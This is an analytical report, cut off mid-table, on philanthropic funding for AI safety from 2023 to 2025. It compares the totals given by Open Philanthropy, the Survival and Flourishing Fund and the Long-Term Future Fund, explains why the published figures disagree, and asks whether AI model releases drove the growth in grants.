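# Philanthropic funding for AI safety, 2023 to 2025, and whether it followed AI model releases

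## The funders, the path of a grant and the model releases

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is charitable money meant to reduce the risk that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe. It pays for research on making and testing AI systems so that they behave as intended, security and policy work, and training for people who may enter the field. The term excludes grants on bias, privacy or jobs. When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a small group of donors supplied most of this money, and the largest had been giving since 2015. Their giving changed a lot over the next three years, as AI companies released a series of stronger models. Grant dates can help show whether the releases caused these changes, but they are harder to interpret than they seem.

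### The funders

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was by far the largest funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by Manifund, an online platform for funding charitable projects, puts Open Philanthropy's 2025 AI safety giving at $409 million, compared with $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.2 million for the Long-Term Future Fund.

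Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so Open Philanthropy's staff advise it on how to give its money. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said she and Moskovitz did not hire a team inside their own foundation because they wanted research and grant recommendations that other donors could use too. Other donors were slow to join. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it directed just over $100 million from donors besides Good Ventures in 2024, across all its causes, and more than twice that in 2025.

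Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are less separate than their legal structure suggests. Tuna chairs the two boards described in Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, and Moskovitz sits on both. The couple also hold two of the three seats on the foundation board that Good Ventures lists. Alexander Berger, chief executive since July 2023, wrote in Open Philanthropy's 2024 review that the organisation recommends grants but does not ultimately control the couple's money. He added that both had lately become more involved, and that their views now shaped some decisions that staff would until recently have made alone. A change in Open Philanthropy's giving can therefore start with the staff, who find and judge the grants, or with the couple, who decide how much to spend and on what. The global catastrophic risks (GCR) portfolio, which includes AI and biosecurity, competes for the couple's money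 with a second portfolio for global health and wellbeing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 and organises grant rounds, chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Its method, the S-Process (S for simulation), gives outside evaluators, called Recommenders, a large say. Each Recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do, and Tallinn states how much he values deferring to each Recommender. In the version that Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes, an algorithm goes through the Recommenders one by one, allocating money according to each one's priorities. The Recommenders discuss the result, revise their numbers and run the algorithm again. The funder may then adjust the final amounts.

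One enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get an applicant through this process. In the 2025 round, the evaluators worked in separate tracks. The Main Track recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group in California, and the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000. The institute's total recommendation was the sum of the two, $1,607,000.

The Future of Life Institute, another AI risk charity, joined Tallinn as a second Funder in late 2023. SFF's announcement for that round also included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme in which Tallinn was again the largest Funder. He was the only Funder named in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and again the only one named in 2025. Moskovitz joined him for the main round of 2026.

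The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked on a much smaller scale. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, and closed in August 2026. Most of its grants were between $10,000 and $150,000, often to individuals or new projects. Through 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth about $5 million to $6 million annually. Its public database lists 20 grants for 2025. Part of its money came from the other funders. SFF's late-2023 round recommended $564,000 for the LTFF, and Lightspeed Grants recommended another $197,659, so adding the LTFF's grants to those of its funders counts some dollars twice.

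There were other funders besides these three. The FTX Future Fund, a large donor to the same causes, collapsed shortly before ChatGPT's release. According to Manifund's figures, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was directing about $60 million a year to AI safety by 2025, more than SFF was.

### The path of a grant

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides a grant into five stages and gives typical durations for several of them, which is enough to date the steps of a hypothetical grant. In this example, a grant investigator at Open Philanthropy reads about GPT-4 on the day of its release, 14 March 2023, and calls a university group outside the United States that same day about a multi-year project.

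In the short first stage, "strong interest", the investigator writes up the conversation for a manager or another senior colleague, who decides whether the idea deserves more work. If it does, the investigator asks what the group would do, what could go wrong and how it would use grants of different sizes. For an ordinary grant, this investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. A six-month investigation would bring the imaginary grant to mid-September.

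The investigator now sends a fuller write-up to senior leadership for conditional approval, which often takes one or two weeks. This step effectively decides the grant, since more than 99.5% of past grants that got this far were paid, and most of the exceptions were grants that the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The body that will pay carries out its own legal checks and gives formal approval. It may be the Good Ventures Foundation, for example, or a public charity that hosts donor-advised funds (accounts to which a donor gives assets irrevocably, and from which grants may come much later).

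In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for individuals and for American nonprofits other than universities, 40 days for nonprofits abroad, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. Coefficient Giving measures this wait from conditional approval, the third stage, in its text, but from formal approval in its table. If the 76 days start at conditional approval on 28 September, the university group receives its money on 13 December 2023, nine months after the phone call.

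The public learns of it even later. Coefficient Giving publishes a database entry for most grants "within a few months", according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, though staff sometimes hold an entry until the grantee has made its own announcement. It also asks grantees not to discuss a grant publicly until the money has arrived, according to its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*. If the entry takes three months, it appears in mid-March 2024, a year after the release that prompted the grant and about ten days after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Someone who matched new database entries to recent headlines would therefore link the grant to the wrong model.

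Other grants move much faster. A simple grant to an American nonprofit, with one month of investigation and one week for conditional approval, would have reached its recipient by the middle of May 2023. Some grants skip the first stage, including renewals that are not much larger than the previous grant. Applicants who answer a request for proposals, a public call on stated topics, may go straight to conditional approval. Certain senior staff also have small budgets they can spend outside the standard process. The time from first contact to payment therefore ranges from about two months to nine, and a funder in a hurry can shorten it. These durations describe typical cases and exclude the months an investigator may spend thinking about a field before contacting anyone.

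A database also does not distinguish between when money is promised and when it is spent. A commitment is the full sum a funder promises at approval, even if payment takes years. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for work on AI safety. Counted as a commitment, the whole grant falls in 2025, although it comes to about $8.5 million a year if spread evenly over its term. A few such grants counted this way can make funding appear to surge one year and fall the next.

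The entries can also change after they appear. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving was still adding grants with earlier dates to its database. It also found that the 2025 total for one Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in the two weeks to 1 October 2026, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. A few grants never appear. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* lists the reasons: danger to the grantee, information that a political opponent could use, or a request for privacy. It also mentions delays from a backlog of unwritten pages.

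The timing of SFF grants depends on its calendar of rounds. An organisation that needs money sooner can apply for a Speculation Grant. One member of a panel of volunteers or advisers, working with a set budget, approves these grants outside the round. Other applicants wait for the annual announcement, and payment may come later still. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations. Recipients had already received $6.15 million of this through Speculation Grants. Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the recipients raised money from other donors, and the rest was awaiting distribution. Because SFF makes its decisions in batches, it is hard to tell from a round's published total which month's events influenced it.

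The LTFF's record has different gaps. Its managers used to explain their grants in written payout reports, but these came out slowly and took time away from evaluating applications. *EA Funds has a public grants database* expressed hope that a database would stay more up to date. The last payout report covers grants up to March 2024, and in October 2026 staff were still adding grants from the first quarter of that year.

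### The model releases

Eight releases serve as reference points for the period.

| Date | Release | Developer and character |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI; a free chat interface to a language model |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI; a much stronger successor to the model behind ChatGPT |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic; the largest model of its Claude 3 family |
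| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI; trained to reason at length before it answers |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company; a reasoning model that anyone could download |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI; a stronger reasoning model, previewed on 20 December 2024 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI; quick answers and long reasoning in one system |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic; aimed at programming and long tasks with software tools |

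The eight model releases are unevenly spaced. Nearly a year passed between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whereas four of the eight fall in 2025. The last, Claude Opus 4.5, came too late to affect that year's payments much, because even on the two-month path, a grant prompted by it would have reached its recipient in January 2026. The date for o3 is debatable, since a donor who followed the field closely would have seen its test results in the December preview, four months before the public could use it.

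Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models released years apart. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's full o1 model 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 150 in August 2025. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies about 8 points a year in the earlier period.

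AI capability rose throughout these years, so it will correlate with anything else that rose, including share prices and the number of people funders employed. A rise in grants alongside a rise in the capability index is therefore weak evidence of a link. The acceleration in 2024 and the dates of particular releases are more useful, because other possible explanations for the rise in grants may not share that timing.

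### Three explanations

One explanation of the changes in giving is that donors and their advisers became willing to spend more after a release shock, meaning a model that sharply changes what people believe AI can do. Another is that giving followed the donors' wealth, which for Moskovitz depended heavily on Meta's share price and for some other donors included equity in AI companies. A third is that the funders' own strategy and staffing set the pace, through the number of grantmakers they had hired, the budgets they had planned and their cost-effectiveness bar, the minimum expected good per dollar that they require of a grant. These explanations predict different outcomes in a year of large releases and flat donor wealth. If releases drive giving, new commitments should rise some months after the releases, because grants take time to investigate and approve. If wealth drives it, commitments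 should stay roughly level. If strategy and staffing drive it, commitments could rise, fall or stay level depending on earlier hiring and budget decisions, and the turning points should fall near changes of plan. Such a year is harder to find among donors who own shares in AI companies, because a successful release can raise the value of those shares.

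## How much was given each year, and why the totals disagree

Open Philanthropy's own publications give three different totals for its AI safety giving in 2024: $46 million, roughly $50 million and $168 million. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports roughly $50 million for research projects in technical AI safety, while *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports $46 million for the same category. The $168 million, from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), also includes security and field-building, meaning grants that train, advise or connect people who may work on AI safety.

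The available figures for 2022 and 2023 are estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking at the time, wrote in October 2023 that it had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022, and that she had recommended a similar amount so far in 2023. Stephen McAleese used funders' public databases to estimate, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants came to about $46 million in 2023. A report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues lists the Long-Term Future Fund's payouts, but it covers 16 months rather than a calendar year.

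The table shows the figures by funder in millions of dollars. A dash means these sources have no figure for that year that fits the row's definition.

| Funder and what the figure covers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy: technical research, estimate by the head of the programme | about 25 | about 25 by October | – | – | Ajeya Cotra |
| Open Philanthropy: technical research, published totals | – | – | 46 (at first "roughly" 50) | 157 | Coefficient Giving; Berger for the first 2024 figure |
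| Open Philanthropy: commitments for technical research, security and field-building | – | – | 168 | 351 | Coefficient Giving |
| Open Philanthropy: AI safety grants in its public database | – | about 46 | – | – | McAleese |
| Open Philanthropy: database entries for its main AI fund | – | – | – | 324.3 | Manifund |
| Open Philanthropy: main AI fund plus the GCR Opportunities Fund | – | – | – | 409.3 | Manifund |
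| Survival and Flourishing Fund: all causes | – | 33 | 41 | 35 | Manifund, from the fund's own chart |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund: AI only | – | about 30 | – | about 29.4 | McAleese for 2023; an independent count for 2025 |
| LTFF: all causes, rough annual level | 5–6 | 5–6 | 5–6 | 1.2 | Manifund |
| LTFF: all causes, more exact figures | 12.16 for January 2022 to April 2023 | 6.67 | – | – | Bergal and colleagues; McAleese for 2023 |
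| LTFF: AI only | – | about 4.3 | – | – | McAleese |

No row in the table covers all four years with a precise and consistent definition. The best pair of figures for measuring a change is $168 million and $351 million, because Coefficient Giving published both together and used the same categories. However, it did not publish a list of the grants behind them, so outsiders cannot check what the figures include.

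### Open Philanthropy's totals

The table lists $46 million for both 2023 and 2024, but the two figures cover different kinds of grant. For 2023, McAleese aimed to count grants for research on the risks of advanced AI, though his examples include $245,000 for a training programme as well as $6.9 million for Epoch AI. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2024 covers only technical research. Comparing the two directly would make it look as if Open Philanthropy's giving did not change between those years.

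For technical research alone, Cotra's estimate is a better guide to 2023. She had recommended about $25 million by mid-October, and at the same pace the year would have ended near $32 million. By that estimate, technical giving grew from about $25 million in 2022 to perhaps $32 million in 2023 and $46 million in 2024, then jumped to $157 million in 2025. The early figures are uncertain because they combine a manager's rounded estimates with totals published later, but they suggest moderate growth in 2024.

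McAleese's $46 million for 2023 and the $168 million for 2024 also don't show that giving more than tripled, because it is unclear how much of Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety training McAleese's count includes. Open Philanthropy filed some of these training grants under a different heading from its AI research, so a search by heading can miss them. For example, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $2,381,609 for MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", although the site had a separate heading for "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

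If the later totals include the technical figures, technical research accounted for roughly $111 million of the $183 million increase in 2025, and its share of the total rose from 27% to 45%. Funding for technical research more than tripled, while the remaining funding, for security and field-building, grew by 59%, from $122 million in 2024 to $194 million in 2025.

Manifund instead calculated a 2025 figure by filtering Coefficient Giving's public database. Coefficient Giving now groups its grants into funds, and as of 15 October 2026, its Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million. This is less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical work, security and field-building, even though those three headings don't include policy and the fund should be the broader category.

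This could happen in several ways. Some field-building grants may be listed under the GCR Opportunities Fund, which had 43 grants worth $85.0 million for the same year. Other grants may not be in the database yet. Money from outside donors may also be missing, because Berger says the database generally omits grants that Open Philanthropy advised for donors other than Good Ventures, partly to avoid taking undue credit for them. These donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024.

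Manifund adds the two funds to get the $409.3 million. This sum may be too high, because the GCR Opportunities Fund covers catastrophic risks in general and may include grants that have little to do with AI. It may also be too low, because it leaves out unpublished grants. These errors could roughly cancel, but people outside the organisation can't check whether they do.

AI was still a small part of Open Philanthropy's giving at the start of this period. In its 2023 review, Open Philanthropy reported giving more than $750 million a year, so McAleese's figure of $46 million was at most about 6% of the total. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, and the $351 million was about a third of that. The two AI figures use different definitions, which exaggerates the change but is unlikely to explain all of it.

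### Did technical grants collapse after 2022?

In late October 2024, Thomas Barnes spent a few hours classifying the entries in Open Philanthropy's grants database. He divided the AI grants into policy and non-policy, then sorted the non-policy grants by research area and grouped the areas into clusters. He relied mostly on grant titles, occasionally searching for more detail, and warned that there were errors.

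Barnes found $28 million in technical grants for 2024 up to that point. Of this, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI models can do. Technical funding had fallen since its peak in 2022, and excluding evaluations it had fallen by about 80%. This worried Barnes, who argued that better tests might show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them.

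A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that the figures for 2024 were not comparable with those for earlier years, because two months of 2024 remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website. The staff member described the $28 million as a modest underestimate, but the later totals of $46 million to $50 million suggest it was a large one. If Open Philanthropy had committed $46 million evenly over the year, about $38 million would have come in the first ten months, $10 million more than Barnes found. The gap might also reflect a rush of approvals at the end of the year, or a different definition of technical work.

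His starting figure for 2022 is a bigger problem. Evaluations received 68% of the $28 million, or about $19 million, which leaves about $9 million for everything else. If that was a fall of 80%, the same areas must have received about $45 million in 2022. But Cotra estimated that all technical grants that year, including evaluations, came to about $25 million.

Barnes and Cotra may have defined the category differently. Barnes's non-policy group included some field-building and grants that he could not assign to one area, while Cotra was describing the grants of a single programme. Cotra had access to internal records that Barnes lacked, but she only began making grants in the autumn of 2022, so other people were in charge for most of the year she was estimating. Neither figure is precise enough to establish the 2022 level.

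The fall looks much smaller in the full-year figures for 2024. Berger reports that the technical team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). This leaves between $21 million and $25 million for other technical work that year. That is about half the $45 million implied by Barnes's percentages, but little or no lower than Cotra's $25 million for all technical grants in 2022.

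The emphasis on evaluations was real, since Barnes and Berger both found it, but its share over the full year was closer to half than two thirds. In their reply, staff attributed many of these grants to a request for proposals on the subject. The evidence that funding for other research collapsed is much weaker. A real 80% cut in the two years after ChatGPT would be strong evidence that impressive models did not make Open Philanthropy spend more on technical safety. But a change in how grants were labelled, followed by a delay in publishing them, could produce much of the same pattern.

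### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the LTFF

SFF's giving rose 24%, from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024, then fell 15% to $35 million in 2025. These totals, which Manifund takes from a chart on SFF's homepage, cover all causes. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its commitments in 2025, the year SFF's giving fell.

To estimate how much of the 2025 money went to AI, an independent analyst looked at the websites of all 89 recommended organisations and assigned each to one or two causes. Counting only those that clearly worked mainly on AI gave $28.2 million. Adding the full amount for organisations that did some AI work gave $30.6 million. The midpoint, $29.4 million, is 86% of the $34.2 million in the analysis, with a range of 82% to 89%.

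McAleese estimates that SFF gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, including grants from the parallel programme, Lightspeed Grants. That is nearly the same as the 2025 estimate. There is no equally careful classification for 2024. If the AI share that year was also 86%, SFF gave about $35 million to AI work. But the analyst who sorted the 2025 list had the impression that SFF's other causes were shrinking over time, so the AI share may have been lower in 2024. If it was, AI grants rose and fell less than SFF's total.

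The LTFF's giving fell much more sharply. By Manifund's figures, it gave $1,156,340 in 2025, between 77% and 81% less than its usual $5 million to $6 million a year. Two separate records agree on the 2025 amount, so the drop is less likely to be the result of missing entries. The fund had planned to spend $8.4 million in 2024, according to McAleese, but it spent less than that.

Manifund's rough figure probably understates the LTFF's grants in 2022. Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF paid out $12.16 million, in 327 grants, between January 2022 and April 2023. McAleese reports that it granted $6.67 million in all of 2023. Even if it paid out all of that by the end of April, it would have granted $5.5 million in 2022. If its 2023 grants were spread evenly over the year, the 2022 figure would be about $9.9 million. The LTFF's grantmaking may therefore have been falling well before 2025.

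McAleese estimates that about two thirds of the LTFF's grants concerned AI, which gives his figure of $4.3 million for 2023. Applying this share to other years would be guesswork, but the amounts are too small to affect the field's total much. The LTFF matters more for the kind of grantee it funds. McAleese found a median AI safety grant of $25,000 at the LTFF, compared with $100,000 at SFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, so the decline mostly affected individuals and very small projects.

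### Grants that last several years

Some of the increase in 2025 is money for later years. Two large examples are Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact and a $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Each grant covers three years, and together they total $54.3 million.

McAleese smooths the annual totals instead of counting commitments in full or spreading them evenly. He noticed that Open Philanthropy's totals swung widely from year to year because of large awards, such as an $11 million, five-year grant in 2021, so he used a moving average. In his revised version, each year's average is 0.4 times that year's grants plus 0.6 times the previous year's average. A grant therefore raises the average most in its first year and by less each year after that.

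Applied to the $54.3 million, and treating both grants as starting in January 2025, the three methods give these results:

| Method | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment in the year of the grant | $54.3m | $0 | $0 |
| Even spread over the term | $18.1m | $18.1m | $18.1m |
| Contribution to the moving average | $21.7m | $13.0m | $7.8m |

Counting commitments puts the money in the year of the decision, so it better shows when a funder changed its mind. But a funder that switches from annual grants to three-year grants then seems to triple its support. Spreading each grant evenly over its term better shows what grantees can spend, though it moves much of the money away from the date of the decision. A moving average shows trends but makes turning points hard to find, because a sudden increase takes several years to appear in full.

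The two grants account for only part of the 2025 increase. Spreading them over their terms would take $36.2 million off Coefficient Giving's 2025 total of $351 million, leaving about $315 million, still 87% more than in 2024. A proper correction would spread every long grant in both years, including earlier grants that were still paying out, and would require the term of each. Without those terms, it is safer to say that commitments doubled than that the field's annual income did.

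### Money that appears twice, or late

Open Philanthropy, one of the LTFF's funders, gave it $3.1 million in 2023. McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice. He also notes that $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million AI safety programme came from Open Philanthropy, so a list that includes both funders would need the same correction.

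A grantee's own announcement can lead to the same money being counted again. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) gives the organisation's total commitments for 2025 and names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. The $28.7 million grant must be most of that total, so adding the announced total to the figures in the funders' databases would count nearly all of it twice. Another of the five supporters, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has received Open Philanthropy grants, so some of its support for FAR.AI may also have come originally from Open Philanthropy.

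Manifund's list for 2025, the broadest for that year, counts some money twice, but the amounts are small. Its figures for all funders add up to about $566 million, of which $121 million came from funders other than Coefficient Giving, SFF and the LTFF. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors for urgent grants, gave $1.75 million through Manifund, so both funders' totals include that money. BlueDot appears as both a recipient and a grantmaker, but it passed on only $9,516 in 2025. Manifund concludes that the double counting does not substantially change the overall numbers, and these cases support that.

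Late entries distort the totals more, especially for recent years. In August 2026 Manifund listed 226 Coefficient Giving grants for 2025, worth about $400 million. By mid-October it listed 232, worth $409.3 million. Some entries had also been moved out by then, since the GCR Opportunities Fund's 2025 total dropped by $12 million over the same period. A count made in the January or February after a year ends, when people usually want one, would miss much more.

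Records can stay incomplete for years. The LTFF's public database lists 700 grants totalling $30.6 million since 2017, but a chart kept by its parent organisation shows 823 grants totalling $35.5 million, so about 14% of the money is missing from the database. Some of the omissions may be deliberate. In the period that Bergal and colleagues cover, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which were worth $1.41 million in total.

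Larger compilations have these problems too. Manifund launched Trace, a database of AI safety grants, in August 2026 and said it tracked $2.8 billion. By 1 November the total had risen to $3.5 billion, as Manifund added new grants and older ones it had missed. Manifund warns that AI systems assigned most of the cause labels and may have made mistakes, and that it has guessed totals for funders that do not report theirs. Individual grants account for only 9% of the $47 million that Trace records for the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Most of the rest is a lump estimate, including most of the $15 million for 2025. A total like this can rise because a guess has improved, even if giving has not changed.

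### The comparison with climate philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, estimates in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that philanthropic funding for climate risk mitigation was about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives a total of about $450 million to $750 million for the whole AI safety and security field in 2024.

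Counts of individual grants give much lower totals than this. McAleese's table for 2024 adds up to $111.2 million. A more generous count includes $168 million from Open Philanthropy, $41 million from SFF and up to $6 million from the LTFF. Longview Philanthropy directed just over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so it contributed at most about $30 million in 2024. This brings the total to up to about $245 million, which still includes SFF's grants to other causes. Climate philanthropy would then be 37 to 61 times as large.

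Part of the difference is money that the sum leaves out. Policy grants are the most obvious candidate, since the categories listed for Open Philanthropy's $168 million do not include them. The organisation also advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. They usually make their own grants, which do not appear in its database. But it directed only about $100 million from all outside donors in 2024, across all its causes. Even if all of it had gone to AI, the total would be about $345 million, and policy grants and smaller funders would have to supply another $100 million to reach the bottom of the range. Spending by AI companies on their own safety teams does not count towards the total, because the comparison is with philanthropy.

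The comparison is also very rough. "About 20 times" could be rounded, and the range for climate funding is so wide that the ratio cannot be exact at both ends. If the true ratio were 30, the lower climate figure would imply $300 million for AI, which is close to the itemised sum. Still, there is some reason to take the higher estimate seriously, because it comes from an appeal for more donors, and a smaller total for AI would have made the appeal stronger. The organisation that wrote the appeal also knew about grants that outsiders could not see.

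The 2025 figures make the implied 2024 total of $450 million to $750 million harder to accept. Manifund's list for 2025 comes to about $566 million, before any correction for overlaps. If both figures were right, funding grew by about a quarter at most in 2025, and may have shrunk, even though the field's largest funder more than doubled its commitments that year. It is more likely that the climate comparison defined AI safety and security more broadly than Manifund did, or that the 2024 estimate was too high.

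## The case that model releases moved the money

Open Philanthropy more than doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025, while the best AI models were improving faster than before. That timing is consistent with releases moving the money, but the case also requires a mechanism and some sign that funders acted on it. A release could plausibly affect funding by changing donors' estimate of the risk, by making safety research more productive by giving researchers better models to study, or by bringing new donors and applicants into the field.

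### Three routes from a release to a grant

A funder that compares projects by cost-effectiveness can score each one as p × r × V ÷ c, where p is the probability of an AI catastrophe, r is the share of that probability the project would remove, V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe and c is the project's cost. The funder then supports the projects that score above its threshold. No real process is this tidy, but the formula separates the effects a model release could have.

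A change in the donor's estimate of the risk changes p. If the estimate rises from 5% to 10%, every score doubles, and any project that had reached at least half the bar now meets it. The size of this effect depends on how much the release surprises the donor. A donor who already expected a model like GPT-4 in 2023 learns little from its release. A release can also lower some scores. If it convinces the donor that dangerous systems will arrive in three years rather than ten, r falls for slow research because it may finish too late to help.

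Better models can raise r. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI system will deceive its testers needs a system capable of deceiving them. Stronger models can also lower c by doing some of the research, such as writing and checking code. New donors add money and new applicants add projects to choose from, without changing the score of any existing project.

Coefficient Giving, still called Open Philanthropy at the time, described all three effects in its October 2025 appeal to other donors. On risk, it cited GPT-5, which had reached OpenAI's internal "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. It also cited a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months, models had reached some of those capabilities.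 On productivity, it wrote that new models had given safety researchers useful tools, including some for proving mathematically that code does what it should. It added that AI progress had drawn many more qualified researchers to safety work and increased the political appetite for advocacy. An organisation asking for money has a reason to call the moment urgent, so the appeal is better evidence of what the funder believed than of how much more it gave as a result.

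The three effects should appear differently in grant records. A higher estimate of the risk should increase spending on every kind of safety work, including policy and training. Better models should shift money towards experiments on those models. New donors should appear as new names, giving money that did not come from the older funders.

### Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls

The most direct link between a release and a set of grants comes from two requests for proposals that Open Philanthropy published on 10 November 2023, almost eight months after GPT-4 came out. One offered funding for benchmarks that test agents built from large language models. The other covered research on the effects of language models, such as opinion polls, expert forecasts and randomised trials of how the models affect productivity.

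Cotra (2023) began *Two New Requests for Proposals* with the "surprisingly rapid progress" of models like GPT-4. Open Philanthropy made the same connection in its 2023 review, where it presented the requests as a way to understand the "onslaught of new AI models" and other tools from the past year.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in the benchmark call. Some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks could not settle the dispute. Most consisted of self-contained questions, whereas an agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Worried and sceptical experts had even made the same forecasts about scores on some well-known benchmarks. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted tasks from real professions, with the hardest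 tasks taking a human expert a few hours or more. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improved, so they could serve as a warning.

This reasoning holds even if GPT-4 didn't raise anyone's estimate of the risk. Open Philanthropy was paying to find out which experts were right, and the answer mattered more once agents existed and might soon be useful. The rules of the call also tied the money closely to new models. Applicants had to run at least one agent on their tasks, and tests of plain chatbots did not qualify. Two of Open Philanthropy's examples of agents, AutoGPT and OpenAI's GPTs, appeared in 2023, so few of these projects would have made sense two years earlier.

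Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $0.3 million to $3 million each under the benchmark call, which it closed on 26 July 2024 after funding $25 million. That total equals Cotra's rough estimate for all the technical grants Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022. One grant near the top of the range gave Stanford University $2,937,000 for tests of agents' hacking ability. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Percy Liang, who led the project, also received Open Philanthropy's support for Cybench, a set of hacking tests now regularly used to check new models before release.

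Coefficient Giving records that the second call closed on 3 May 2024 after $2 million in grants, including money for an expert panel to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. The two calls opened on the same day and cited the same progress, but the first led to more than twelve times as much money. Benchmarks are expensive, partly because the grants had to cover computing costs, and that may explain much of the gap. The size of the response depended on what kinds of project the staff asked for and what applicants could offer, as well as on the shock of GPT-4.

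It is also unclear how much the benchmark call added to total spending. Without it, some of the money might have gone to other technical grants or gone unspent that year. Apart from agent benchmarks, Open Philanthropy's technical funding in 2024 was no higher than Cotra's total for 2022. A general rise in concern about AI should have increased funding for other research too. The pattern looks more like a response to having better models to study, with the new money going to work that those models had made possible.

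Open Philanthropy also wrote in its 2023 review that its grants to confront catastrophic risks had not increased much yet. The same review is some evidence against the idea that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed the organisation's estimate of the risk. It described the degree of public interest as a surprise, but not the technical developments behind it, because Open Philanthropy had supported work on AI risk since 2015. Cotra, however, called the progress surprising. Both accounts can be true if Open Philanthropy had long expected very capable AI, but not quite so soon. Even then, it had less to learn from ChatGPT than someone who had never thought about the subject.

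It is unclear whether all of this money reduced risk. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that better benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but decided that the benefits were greater. One grant of $1,045,620 went to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose research includes building more capable agents. The grants fit the definition of AI safety funding because of their purpose, whatever their effect.

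In early 2025, Open Philanthropy issued a successor call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, which offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant for harder benchmarks, better evaluation methods and ways to give outside testers access to models. Applications were open by 5 February, 16 days after the release of DeepSeek R1. A call of this size takes time to prepare, so R1 probably didn't prompt it. It more likely grew out of the first benchmark call, which had closed the previous July.

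### Funds that began after ChatGPT

Several new grant programmes opened in the 13 months after ChatGPT's release, and two more had opened by early 2025. If releases bring new donors into the field, their money should appear in these programmes.

| Programme | Start | Founder | Main sources of money | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants | June 2023 | Lightcone Infrastructure | Jaan Tallinn | $5m planned, $9.62m recommended |
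| Manifund regranting | Summer 2023 | Manifund | An anonymous donor; SFF | About $2m in 2023 |
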